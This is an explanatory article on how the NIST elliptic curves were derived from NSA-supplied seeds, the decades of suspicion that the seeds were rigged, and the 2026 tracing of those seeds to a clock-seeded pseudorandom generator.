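# What the October 2026 tracing of the NIST curve seeds means for suspicions of an NSA backdoor

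## What are the NIST curves, and what does a seed do?

The NIST curves are five elliptic curves (P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2000. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is an equation with a rule for adding its solutions, and programs use this rule to sign documents and agree on encryption keys. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (FIPS 186-2, 2000) recommended the curves for US government use. Industry also adopted them, and two now help secure much of the web.

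Each curve contains one constant made by running a 160-bit number, the seed, through a hash function, a program that scrambles its input beyond recognition. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. For decades some people suspected that the agency had searched for seeds that led to curves it could break. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had traced the seeds to an ordinary pseudorandom generator started from the clock. How much that matters depends on how a seed is used to make a curve and how much control it gives the person who picks it.

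### Adding points

All five curves have an equation of the same shape:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means that every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. The whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with this arithmetic, form a prime field. A point on the curve is a pair (x, y) from the field that satisfies the equation. The curve also has one extra point, the "point at infinity", which behaves like zero because adding it to another point leaves that point unchanged.

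The rule for adding points is easiest to picture over ordinary decimal numbers, where the equation's graph is a smooth curve. The straight line through points P and Q meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that point in the x-axis gives P + Q. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent at that point instead. Over a prime field, the points don't form a smooth curve, but the same algebra works. If P = (x₁, y₁) and Q = (x₂, y₂), the slope is λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and the sum has coordinates x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

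Johnson, Menezes and Vanstone (2001), in *The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA)*, give an example of adding two points on the curve y² = x³ + x + 4 with p = 23, which has 29 points. The line through (4, 7) and (13, 11) has slope 4/9, which equals 3 mod 23 because 9 × 3 = 27 leaves remainder 4. The sum's x-coordinate is 3² − 4 − 13 = −8, or 15 mod 23, and its y-coordinate is 6, so the sum is (15, 6).

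Adding the point G = (0, 2) to itself repeatedly gives 2G = (13, 12), 3G = (11, 9), 4G = (1, 12) and so on, with no obvious pattern, until 29G is the point at infinity. Computing a multiple is quick even when the multiplier is enormous, because repeated doubling gives 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and a 256-bit multiplier needs only a few hundred such steps. Finding the multiplier from the result is much harder on a large curve. Someone who sees only G and the point (17, 9) has to work out that the multiplier was 12. On the toy curve they can look it up in the list of multiples, but the list for P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ entries.

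The discrete logarithm problem is to find k, given G and a multiple kG. Every system built on the NIST curves is secure only if this problem is hard. The best general attack in the public literature for non-quantum computers is Pollard's rho method. The number of steps it takes is roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve, or about 2¹²⁸ for P-256. Older systems use a discrete logarithm problem among plain numbers mod p, where faster methods exist, so their keys have to be much longer. Johnson and colleagues give shorter keys as the main attraction of elliptic curves. But mathematicians have found special families of curves on which the problem is far easier, and the suspicion about the NSA is that there might be another such family that only the agency knew about.

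### Keys and signatures

Each NIST curve comes with a fixed point G, called the base point. A user picks a secret whole number d, the private key, and publishes the multiple Q = dG as the public key. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem on that curve can recover d from Q.

The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, ECDSA, uses such a pair to sign messages. The signer hashes the message to a number e, picks a fresh secret number k, and computes the point kG. The signature consists of r, the x-coordinate of that point, and s = (e + dr)/k, both taken mod n, where n is the number of points on the curve. A recipient computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q, which works out to kG if the signer knew d, and checks that its x-coordinate matches r, all without learning d. An attacker who learned d could sign anything in the owner's name. People also use the same curves to agree on encryption keys,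 and an attacker with those private keys could read the traffic.

### The five curves

The number in each curve's name is the length of p in bits. A strength of 128 bits means that the best general attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. The strengths below come from NIST's current standard for curves, *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), except for the P-192 figure, which NIST gave in 2000.

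| Curve | Strength (bits) | Published seed, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 80 | 3045AE6F C8422F64 ED579528 D38120EA E12196D5 |
| P-224 | 112 | BD713447 99D5C7FC DC45B59F A3B9AB8F 6A948BC5 |
| P-256 | 128 | C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 |
| P-384 | 192 | A335926A A319A27A 1D00896A 6773A482 7ACDAC73 |
| P-521 | 256 | D09E8800 291CB853 96CC6717 393284AA A0DA64BA |

P-256 and P-384 matter most in practice. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points out that they are the curves in the ECDSA certificates that secure much of the web. A certificate is the signed file a browser uses to identify a site. The NSA also included both curves in Suite B, its former list of approved public algorithms, as the *Suite B Implementer's Guide to FIPS 186-3 (ECDSA)* (2010) records. P-192 is too weak under current rules, so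 NIST now allows it only for handling data already protected with it.

The 2000 standard also contained ten curves over binary fields, whose elements are strings of bits instead of remainders mod p. Five of them, B-163 to B-571, have seeds. The other five, the Koblitz curves, have such simple coefficients that they need none. NIST (2019) proposed to deprecate the binary-field curves because industry made little use of them, and did so in 2023.

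### From seed to curve

The designer of a curve like P-256 must choose a prime, two coefficients and a base point. NIST gave reasons for most of these choices. The primes have special forms that make arithmetic fast (the one for P-521 is 2⁵²¹ − 1), and the coefficient of x is −3, also for speed. NIST wrote that any base point of the right order would do and that users might want to generate their own. A carefully chosen base point would not make the discrete logarithm problem easier, because someone who can find logarithms to one base point can convert them to any other with a single division. The seed determines the remaining coefficient, b.

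The procedure comes from X9.62, a standard for the financial industry that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted in 1999. P-192 and P-256 had already appeared in it as examples. NIST printed the same steps in *Recommended Elliptic Curves for Federal Government Use* (1999). For P-256 they go like this:

1. Choose a seed of 160 bits, which is 20 bytes. The published one is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.
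2. Hash the seed with SHA-1, a function that turns any input into 160 scrambled bits. Keep the rightmost 95 bits.
3. Add 1 to the seed, so that it ends in 7E91, and hash again. Keep all 160 bits.
4. Join the two pieces into one number of 255 bits, called c. For P-256 it begins 7EFBA166 and ends 0104FA0D.
5. Find b such that b²c = −27 (mod p). The published b begins 5AC635D8 and ends 27D2604B.
6. Count the points on the curve. If the count is suitable, accept the curve. If not, go back to the first step with another seed.

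The procedure uses a second hash only because one SHA-1 output is too short to fill a 256-bit field. The −27 is the cube of −3, the coefficient of x. If b solves the equation in step 5, so does −b, but this gave nobody a choice on P-256, because with −b the number of points is divisible by 3, 5, 13 and 179, so the curve fails step 6.

Most candidate curves fail at that last step. The number of points is always within about twice the square root of p from p itself, but the exact number is unpredictable without counting. For the NIST curves, it has to be prime. If it were a product of small primes, an attacker could solve the discrete logarithm problem in small pieces and combine the answers. The designer must also discard any curve with exactly p points, and any curve on which a known technique would convert the problem into a manageable one about plain numbers. These tests remove the weak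 families that were publicly known by the late 1990s, but they cannot remove a family that nobody has published.

Most seeds don't produce a usable curve. Valsorda estimates that between one in 192 and one in 521 does, depending on the curve's size. P-256 took more attempts than average. Its seed was the 1,842nd that the generating program tried, according to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). Counting the points on a curve was also slow at the time. In 2001 Johnson and colleagues wrote that finding a good curve over a field of up to about 200 bits took a few hours on a workstation. Ordinary software now does the calculations behind the NIST curves in minutes.

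So generating a curve normally involves rejecting many seeds, and an outsider who sees only the final seed cannot tell why the others were rejected.

### What "verifiably random" covers

Standards writers call a curve "verifiably random" when anyone can recompute its b from a published seed. To check a curve, one hashes the seed as above, forms c, and confirms that b²c = −27 (mod p). A laptop does this in an instant, and all five NIST curves pass.

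This does establish something. SHA-1 is a one-way function: computing its output is easy, while finding an input that gives a chosen output is not feasible. Suppose that a designer knew of one particular b that made a weak curve. The designer could work out which c it required, but would then be stuck, with no way back from c to a seed. For P-256 there would almost certainly be no such seed to find. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds and 2²⁵⁵ possible values of c, so at most one value in 2⁹⁵ has any seed at all. Nobody, the NSA included, could pick b directly. (Cryptographers have since broken SHA-1 for some purposes by finding two inputs with the same output. That is a much easier task than working backwards from a chosen output, and it would not have helped here.)

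Johnson and colleagues also claim that if mathematicians discover a new, rare class of weak curves, a curve made from a random seed will almost certainly not belong to it.

The phrase "from a random seed" is misleading, because NIST's procedure starts with the instruction to "choose an arbitrary 160-bit string", and an arbitrary string need not be random. The check shows that b matches the seed, but not how the seed was chosen. A seed rolled with dice would pass, and so would one that somebody kept, after discarding billions of others, because its curve had a flaw that only they knew how to exploit. Johnson and colleagues title their version of the check "Verifying that an elliptic curve was randomly generated", which overstates what the check shows. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write more carefully that the method gives users "some assurance" against a deliberately weak curve.

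### Generators, timestamps and backdoors

A programmer who needs an arbitrary string usually takes it from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number into a long sequence that looks random. The same starting number always produces the same sequence, so anyone who guesses that number can reproduce the whole sequence. This is dangerous for secret keys unless the starting number is unguessable, and cryptographers use specially designed generators to make them. The ordinary generators that come with programming languages are meant for uses such as simulations. A curve's seed is published with the curve, so reproducing it reveals no secret and can show outsiders how it was generated.

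Programs often start an ordinary generator from the clock. Computers keep time as a timestamp, the number of seconds since 1 January 1970. Valsorda could regenerate the P-256 seed from the timestamp 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into a standard and can exploit. An intelligence agency whose own government relies on the standard would much prefer a backdoor that only its maker can use, called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". This kind depends on a number that the maker keeps secret. Other people may notice the backdoor, or even prove that it could exist, without being able to use it.

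A badly chosen seed could not work that way, because the seed is only the input to a hash and has no secret key behind it. The weakness would lie in the published curve, and any mathematician who discovered the same weak family could exploit it. Valsorda finds this reassuring. The NSA would indeed have been taking a serious risk with American communications, but it might have done so anyway if it believed it was decades ahead of everyone else.

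## Why was the NSA suspected of choosing the seeds?

Suspicion of the NSA is about as old as the curves. In the late 1990s the ANSI committee drafting X9.62 needed example curves, and the NSA volunteered to "contribute" some. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (2024), by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, dates the worry about manipulated curves to that offer. Bernstein and Lange are the most persistent critics of the NIST curves, and Bernstein designed the main competitor, Curve25519.

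Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, gave the committee its seeds. Alfred Menezes, who had chaired the committee, told this in writing to Steve Weis, a security engineer who looked into the history in 2023. Weis told the story on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023).

Menezes and the mathematician Neal Koblitz later explained that the bankers' standards committee took curves from the NSA because counting the points on a random curve was still "a formidable challenge" in 1997. Bernstein and Lange doubt this, citing a 1998 paper whose authors tested 3,569 curves over a 240-bit field in 52 hours on one desktop computer and found 16 with a prime number of points. People outside the NSA also made curves for the same standard. Weis noticed that some of its seeds spell out, in ordinary character codes, the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at Certicom, which sold elliptic-curve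 products. So by the time ANSI adopted the standard in 1999, the committee could probably have made a curve the size of P-256 without the NSA, though one the size of P-521 would have been much harder.

The committee responded to the worry with the "verifiably random" procedure. It wrote that the check "serves as proof" of random generation as long as nobody can invert SHA-1, which overstates what the check shows. NIST then published the seeds, still without an explanation of how they were chosen.

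### The first complaints

People were already arguing about the seeds in public in June 1999, on the Usenet group sci.crypt. Don Johnson, later first author on the ECDSA paper, welcomed the new curves as a government endorsement of the technology in *NIST annouces set of Elliptic Curves* (Johnson 1999). On 17 June Bill Unruh replied wryly that a paranoid reader would take them for the curves the NSA had cracked.

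Johnson thought the seeds should calm such fears. If weak curves were very rare, nobody could find one by trying seeds, and if they were common, somebody else would discover them.

Michael Scott, a cryptographer in Ireland, answered the same day that this was the problem. "Where the random seed S came from, nobody knows," he wrote. If one curve in a million had a flaw that only "they" knew about, he argued, "they" could generate a million seeds, keep one that led to a flawed curve, and get everyone to use it. Since the agency had far more computing power than anyone else, Scott thought the figure might be a billion.

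He also asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" and suggested that NIST could have set b to as many digits of π as would fit below p, then added 1 repeatedly until the number of points was prime. Nobody would suspect the NSA of having chosen the digits of π.

John Savard suggested that the NSA didn't feel distrusted, and so felt free to pick the best values, as it had with the S-boxes in DES. DES was the US encryption standard of the 1970s, and its S-boxes are tables of numbers that its designers left largely unexplained. This precedent gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. The unexplained numbers turned out to strengthen DES against an attack that academics published only around 1990. But the government's experts had evidently known about that attack for more than a decade before the public did, and rigging a curve would have required the same kind of secret knowledge.

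Scott's complaint had little effect. In 2000, an industry group copied the curves into its own standard, SEC 2, and repeated that they had been "chosen verifiably at random". But in 2005, Brainpool, a mainly German group, called the lack of explanation for the seeds a "major issue" and derived the seeds for its own curves from π and e. In November 2007, *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, still took the published seeds as an assurance that the curves were random, and raised concerns about the base points instead.

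### 2013

In a talk in May 2013, Bernstein and Lange again raised the possibility that the NSA had searched through a billion curves. A few weeks later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) describes the most relevant reports, from September 2013. According to these reports, the NSA had a $250-million-a-year programme to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and to influence standards. The reports singled out one NIST standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the same two agencies as the curves and also used elliptic curves.

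Scott's scenario no longer sounded paranoid. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that year, "I no longer trust the constants," and said he believed the NSA had manipulated them through its relationships with industry. Ten years later, a reader quoted the remark in a comment under Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) and asked how well it had held up. The reader thought the curves no longer looked quite so bad.

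The doubts also reached a wider technical audience. Slashdot's *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?*, posted on 11 September 2013, acknowledged that there was no known attack on the curves. But the poster wrote that "it's common practice to never use unexplainable magic numbers in cryptography standards", especially numbers picked by an intelligence agency. The poster suggested that it might be time to re-evaluate everything built on the curves unless NIST or the NSA could explain the seeds.

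The post combines two complaints. The first is that the NSA rigged the seeds in 1997, for which nobody has produced direct evidence, such as a document, a witness or an attack. The second is that the NSA asked the world to rely on numbers whose origin nobody outside could check, which was true whether or not the seeds were rigged. A mailing-list poster who signed as Nemo explained the second complaint well. Designers who want to show they have nothing to hide normally start from numbers that they obviously didn't choose for the purpose, such as the square roots of 2 and 3 in SHA-1. Random-looking seeds make "it look like you wanted to try a few", or a great many, until you found one with a property you wanted to hide.

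Outsiders tried to check. In *Safe ECC usage*, a message to an internet standards list, Mike asked whether anyone still had the committee's correspondence from about 1997. Weis filed freedom-of-information requests around 2018. NIST told him it had no documentation, and the NSA replied once and then stopped responding.

### Rigidity

Bernstein and Lange turned the second complaint into a formal test. In October 2013 they announced SafeCurves, a website that rates curves against a list of criteria. They were mainly concerned with curves that are hard to implement safely, but one criterion was rigidity, which requires a curve's designers to explain their choices fully enough to show that they had almost no freedom in making them. Curve25519's equation, for example, contains the constant 486662 because that is the smallest value that meets the design's stated requirements.

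The NIST curves fail the test. SafeCurves rates them "manipulatable" because the process that generated them has "a large unexplained input", the seed. The rating reflects how much choice the designer had, so it would be the same even if Solinas had chosen the seeds at random.

Brainpool's curves pass, but Bernstein and Lange asked why Brainpool used π and e instead of √2 and √3, and SHA-1 instead of a newer hash. Each choice is reasonable, but so are the alternatives, and a dishonest designer could try all the combinations. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues showed how to generate more than a billion Brainpool-like curves this way, each with a plausible explanation, and computed more than a million of them. So Scott's digits of π would have been less of a guarantee than he thought.

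Valsorda considers rigidity overrated for much the same reason. No choice is objectively best, and people can argue rationally for many different ones. This is fair, but a billion explanations give a cheat only about 2³⁰ curves to pick from, while an unexplained 160-bit seed allows as many as the cheat has time to test.

*How to manipulate curve standards* features a corrupt standards authority called Jerry, who publishes a curve with supporting data to win the public over. The paper gives the NIST seeds as an example of such data. A footnote adds that the paper is not a history of which standards anyone has really sabotaged, but the real Jerry had already recognised himself in the character.

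### "Give Bob and Jerry a raise"

In July 2014, soon after a first version of the paper went online, Solinas emailed Bernstein with the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". He wrote that he had enjoyed the paper and could now cross becoming "an evil Internet meme" off his bucket list. Bernstein replied in September and asked where the seeds had come from.

Solinas replied that "we" had made all the seeds by hashing a humorous message, he thought with SHA-1. He said nobody could remember the exact message or how they had hashed it. He regretted this, "since we could prove our innocence by disclosing the details".

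The following June, Bernstein asked for more clues and offered to use a computer cluster on the problem. Solinas believed the message had included a counter, a number that goes up by one with each attempt, to supply a new seed whenever a curve failed. The wording was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule". Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and didn't remember the details either. They had looked for archives and found none, and Solinas wrote that they "really didn't think it would ever matter".

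Bernstein and Lange hashed many messages of this kind, found no match, and eventually moved their computers to other work. They published the emails in 2024, the year after Solinas died. They also point out that most readers would not take a "random" seed to mean a joke with a counter.

Bernstein and Lange also don't accept that the lost message would have proved anyone's innocence. A cheat could have searched through jokes as easily as through random numbers. With 20 people in the office, there are 1,330 ways to name two or three of them. The request can be for a raise or a bonus, it can be big, large or enormous, and it can be for today or this year, with or without "please". Enough variations like these give far more than a billion messages. The podcast's hosts disagreed and thought that once someone found an English phrase, nobody serious would worry about the seeds any more. Bernstein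 and Lange's argument is stronger. There turned out to be no phrase, though finding one would at least have confirmed Solinas's story.

### The search and the bounty

By 2023 the story of the joke had circulated for years. Weis started asking about it that autumn, after the NSA was in the news and an online discussion turned, as usual, to the seeds. Solinas had died early that year, so Weis wrote to people who had known him or worked on the standards. Four of them, including two former NSA employees, told him the same story, but most didn't want him to use their names. One was afraid of embarrassing Solinas. Another remembered the message containing two names, and there was also talk of a counter.

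All four witnesses were repeating an anecdote that probably came from Solinas himself, so their accounts mostly confirm that he told it. Weis's only evidence of his own was that the seeds are 160 bits long, exactly the length of a SHA-1 output. He admitted that this wasn't conclusive and that Solinas could just as well have rolled dice.

Some people found the forgetting itself suspicious. A commenter on Schneier's post did not believe that the NSA's expert had documented nothing, or that the agency had failed to recover the phrase with 25 years of computing power. "More likely they know but won't say," the commenter wrote.

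Weis's research prompted Valsorda to offer a bounty in October 2023 for the inputs to the five hashes. It started at $8,192 and rose to $12,288 with help from other contributors. Half would go to the first person to find the input for any one seed, and half to the first to find all five. The money would be tripled, to $36,864, if the winners gave it to a US charity. Valsorda had in mind people who crack passwords for a living or a hobby, but he would have accepted inputs found by any method, including from an old backup kept by a former NIST employee.

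The full bounty went to ten people at Anthropic in October 2026. One of them was Weis, and another, Amir Omidi, had helped to fund the bounty. According to Valsorda, they chose to donate the money to ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites.

### How many people believed it?

Valsorda wrote in 2023 that fear of rigged seeds existed "mostly amongst non-practitioners", and in 2026 that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) also says that "most researchers trusted the curves already". Weis had met nobody who was really convinced of a backdoor, except in internet forum threads.

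The mathematician John D. Cook (2026), by contrast, writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers themselves suspected a backdoor, and "not without reason", given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

These are all impressions, and neither side offers a count. The continued use of P-256 doesn't settle the matter either, because people also use a curve when government rules or other people's software require it. But the best-known doubters, Schneier, Scott, Bernstein and Lange, are all established in the field. Only Schneier said outright that he believed the NSA had manipulated the constants. Bernstein and Lange argued that nobody could rule it out. After the Snowden disclosures, Scott wrote in *Backdoors in NIST elliptic curves* that he had liked Solinas a lot, and he put the curves down to "naivety rather than malice". He still welcomed the move to other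 curves, because he thought that trust does not come back once it is tarnished.

So probably few specialists were convinced there was a backdoor, though more were uneasy about the unexplained seeds. But specialists could be wrong. Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, called the idea that the seeds were rigged one of the oldest conspiracy theories in cryptography, then warned listeners that he had once dismissed the suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG in the same way.

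## What would it have taken to rig a seed?

To rig a seed, the NSA would have needed a secret way to break some curves and enough attempts to find a seed that led to one of them. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a page on Bernstein and Lange's website, describes a threat in which public researchers have missed an attack that works on a small fraction of curves, but an attacker has discovered it and steered a standard towards one of the vulnerable curves.

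The hash makes it harder for a dishonest designer to get a weak curve. In 2011 the French security agency ANSSI published a 256-bit curve with neither a seed nor an explanation. A dishonest designer who did the same could choose any b, so knowing a single weak curve would be enough. When b has to come from a SHA-1 hash, the designer can only try seeds and see which curves come out, so weak curves have to be common enough to find that way. SafeCurves therefore rates the French curve "trivially manipulatable", one grade below the NIST curves.

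### How long a search takes

If one curve in N is weak, a designer who tries curves at random needs about N attempts on average to find one. If one in 1,000 is weak, the designer has a 63% chance of finding one within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000.

The prime p = 23 is small enough to show a whole search. The NIST equation y² = x³ − 3x + b then allows 23 values of b, two of which (2 and 21) don't give a proper elliptic curve. Only four of the rest give a prime number of points: b = 1 and b = 20 both give 23, b = 8 gives 31, and b = 15 gives 17. Suppose a designer in 1996 secretly knew how to break any curve with exactly p points, a real weakness that became public in 1997. Two of the 23 values of b give such a curve, so the designer would find one after about 12 random attempts on average. The curve would pass the other tests, because its number of points, 23, is prime.

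The same secret would have been useless for rigging a curve the size of P-256. *How to manipulate curve standards* estimates that roughly one in √p curves has exactly p points, which is one in 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit prime. Finding one by trying seeds would take about as many steps as breaking P-256 with Pollard's rho method, so a designer would need a much more common weakness to rig a seed.

Scott's upper guess was that one curve in a billion has the weakness. A weak curve would also have to pass the public tests, which most curves fail. Bernstein, Lange and their six co-authors counted the points on a million curves over the prime used for P-224, and 3,705, or about one in 270, had a prime number of points. Multiplying the two figures gives about 270 billion seeds to try, or 2³⁸. The desktop computer in the 1998 paper that Bernstein and Lange cite took just under a minute per curve, so it would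 have needed some 450,000 years. If one curve in a million had the weakness, the search would have taken that computer 450 years, or 450 such computers one year.

A designer might have been able to search much faster than this. Counting points is the slow part, and if a weak curve can be recognised faster than its points can be counted, the designer can check for the weakness first. Then only a few hundred curves need their points counted, which takes the same desktop a few hours. So how long a search takes depends heavily on how quickly the designer can recognise a weak curve, and nobody can estimate that for a hypothetical weakness.

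The eight researchers ran a search of this kind with a harmless stand-in for the weakness. They called a curve "vulnerable" if b began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens once in 2³² curves. They also required a prime number of points on a companion curve called the twist, which NIST had not required. This left only about one curve in 2¹⁵ acceptable. For the P-256 prime, 41 graphics cards found a seed within seven hours. At 170 million hashes a second per card, that is about 2⁴⁷ seeds, which matches the expected 2³² × 2¹⁵.

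Their procedure was faster than NIST's because it used a newer hash function and took b directly from the output. The NSA also had no such graphics cards in 1997. But the experiment confirms that hashing a seed does not stop someone from searching for a fairly rare property.

### Could a large weak class have stayed secret?

Koblitz and Menezes (2015) make the best-known argument against rigged seeds in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Both have a stake in the question, since Koblitz was one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography and Menezes chaired the committee that accepted the curves. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting the NSA. It uses the search arithmetic to work out how large the class of weak curves would have had to be.

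There are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves over a 256-bit prime field. At least one in 2⁸ passes the public tests, which leaves about 2²⁴⁹. Suppose that the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of these. It would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find a weak one, and the weak class would contain about 2²⁰⁹ curves. Koblitz and Menezes think it "highly unlikely" that researchers would have overlooked such a large family since 1997. Even if the agency had enough computing power to search 2⁸⁰ seeds, it would have needed a weak class of about 2¹⁷⁷ curves.

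Bernstein and Lange don't see why the size of a class of weak curves should affect whether anyone discovers it. They think people find weak curves by studying possible lines of attack. Mathematicians discovered the weakness of curves with exactly p points even though such curves are extremely rare. Curves whose number of points has only small prime factors are also weak, and they are common.

They also doubt that many people have been looking. Researchers with the right knowledge mostly work on other topics, so a new attack on elliptic curves would probably appear only as a by-product of that work.

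Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, gives examples of flaws that escaped public notice for years. The encryption method OCB2 appeared in 2004 and became a standard in 2009, but nobody publicly broke it until 2019. Another, XCBv2, was broken 17 years after publication. His third example is DSA, an older signature standard in which critics in the 1990s accused the NSA of hiding a backdoor. Koblitz and Menezes wrote in 2015 that nobody had found a way to put one there, but other researchers showed in 2016 that it was feasible.

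*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* also gives an example of the NSA being ahead of academic researchers. The agency proposed a hash function called SHA in 1993, then changed it slightly two years later without saying why. About a decade after that, academics found a fast attack on the original version that did not work on the revised one, SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes think the NSA had probably found the attack before it made the change.

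The number of weak curves shows how unusual the weakness would have to be, though Bernstein and Lange are right that it doesn't measure how hard the weakness is to find. Among curves over a prime field with a prime number of points, the publicly known weaknesses that make the discrete logarithm problem easy affect only a tiny share, far too small to hit by trying seeds. A weakness in one curve in a billion, or even one in 2⁴⁰, would be much more common than any of these. The NSA would have had to discover it by 1997 and everyone else would have had to miss it since.

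Koblitz and Menezes also make arguments about the NSA itself. Journalists and experts who saw the Snowden documents reported no sign that the agency was ahead of outsiders on the elliptic-curve problem. The curves came from its defensive side, which worked with industry on strong security in the 1990s, while most of the misconduct Snowden revealed took place after 2001. And in 2005 the NSA approved P-256 and P-384 for classified American communications, which would have been strange if it knew of a weakness that a Russian or Chinese mathematician might also find.

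These arguments are weaker than the one about size. Snowden's documents may not have included the NSA's best mathematics, and outsiders can only guess at what the agency's two sides told each other. In August 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and kept P-384, which some people found suspicious. Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the agency had found a faster general method of computing discrete logarithms. Such a method would weaken every curve of the same size, however the curve had been chosen, so we could learn nothing about the seeds from it.

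### The reply of 2017

In September 2017, Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a flaw in the size argument. The argument assumes that the designer tries seeds until one leads directly to a curve in the weak class. Bernstein and Lange described a less direct method that would work with a far smaller class. Koblitz and Menezes reported it in a later version of their paper, updated in May 2018.

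For P-256, the method needs a class of at least 2⁶¹ weak curves with a prime number of points, and a search through about 2⁷⁰ curves. The designer must therefore have 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose among, or 70 bits of freedom. The traced timestamps leave barely 30 bits, by Valsorda's generous estimate. Without this method, someone trying seeds until one hit a class of 2⁶¹ curves would need about 2¹⁹⁶ attempts, but only 2¹⁶⁰ seeds exist.

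A class of 2⁶¹ curves is 2¹⁴⁸ times smaller than the one in the original argument. The method also undermines the reassurance that a rigged seed has no secret key behind it. According to Bernstein and Lange, the method would work even for a "nobody but us" weakness, so the agency would have had much less reason to fear that a rival could exploit it.

Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they calculated that the method would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, the elementary steps inside a chip, which they thought was "almost certainly" more than the NSA could manage in 1997. They also doubted that the agency knew of any class, even one this small, that academics still had not found. They added that P-384 would have been even harder to rig.

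Bernstein and Lange disputed the claim about capacity. They calculated how many of Intel's mass-produced 1997 processors it would take to do 2⁸⁶ bit operations in a year, and put the cost at about 10% of the NSA's budget. They also noted that the Bitcoin network now does twice that many operations every second. A deadline of a few months would have required more hardware, though they expected further work on the method to reduce the number of operations.

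Spending a tenth of its budget on one curve, in a standard that might never have caught on, would have been extraordinary for the NSA but not impossible. The limits of 1997 computers therefore don't rule out a rigged seed. The stronger objection is still that nobody outside the agency has found a suitable weak class, whether of 2⁶¹ curves or any other size.

### Explanations that leave room for a search

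Explaining a curve, as Brainpool did, doesn't rule out a search either. *How to manipulate curve standards* shows where so many plausible explanations come from, using a made-up 224-bit curve whose every design choice seems to have a good reason. The recipe starts from the digits of cos(1), since earlier designers had used sin(1) and e. It hashes them with SHA3-512, the "state-of-the-art maximum-security" choice, and increases a counter by one until a curve passes the tests.

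One of the resulting coefficients contains the digits BADA55, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A given recipe has about a one in 130,000 (2¹⁷) chance of producing those digits, but the researchers tried about a million recipes, each of which they could have defended just as well.

They reached a million by combining a few modest choices:

- 17 natural constants, such as π and √2, or their reciprocals
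- about three ways of taking digits from the constant
- 10 hash functions
- 9 ways of including a counter
- 6 input lengths, each in two byte orders
- 8 ways of getting two coefficients from one starting value

A reader who sees only the finished recipe is unlikely to think of all these alternatives. The researchers report that people find it "inconceivable" that there could be a million.

Simpler rules leave a designer fewer choices, but still some. If the rule is to take the smallest coefficient that passes the tests, the designer still decides on the security level, the kind of prime, the form of the equation and the tests themselves. The researchers counted 294,912 combinations that a designer could easily justify. Requiring the fastest secure curve is stricter, because anyone can measure speed and reject a slower proposal.

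| Justification for the curve | Curves the designer can choose among |
|---|---|
| Unexplained seed | As many as the designer can test |
| Hashed digits of a natural constant | About 2²⁰ tried, more than 2³⁰ possible |
| Smallest coefficient that passes the tests | 294,912 (about 2¹⁸) |
| Fastest curve that passes the tests | Fewer than 960 (under 2¹⁰) |

The right-hand column also gives the rarest weakness that a dishonest designer could expect to find. With fewer than 960 curves to choose from, for example, the designer would almost certainly not find one with a one-in-a-billion weakness. The researchers knew of no proposal that left only one possible curve.

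An explanation is also of little use if nobody checks it. The researchers found that the procedure in Brainpool's 2005 standard did not produce the standard's own curves, except at the largest size. A later Brainpool document gave a procedure that did. The researchers found no mention of the mismatch in that document or on Brainpool's web pages, and suggested that perhaps nobody had tried to verify the curves.

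### What public study has found

Nobody has published a class of weak curves that the NSA could have reached through the seeds, though AI companies reported weaknesses in December 2026 without publishing details. Koblitz and Menezes wrote in 2018 that no new weak class over prime fields had come to light since 1997. Bernstein wrote in November 2025 that, for almost all curves, the only improvement in computing discrete logarithms apart from small savings in arithmetic had been a factor of √2, or about 1.4, which dates from 1998. He did not find this entirely comforting, because some curves now known to be weak had been proposed for real use.

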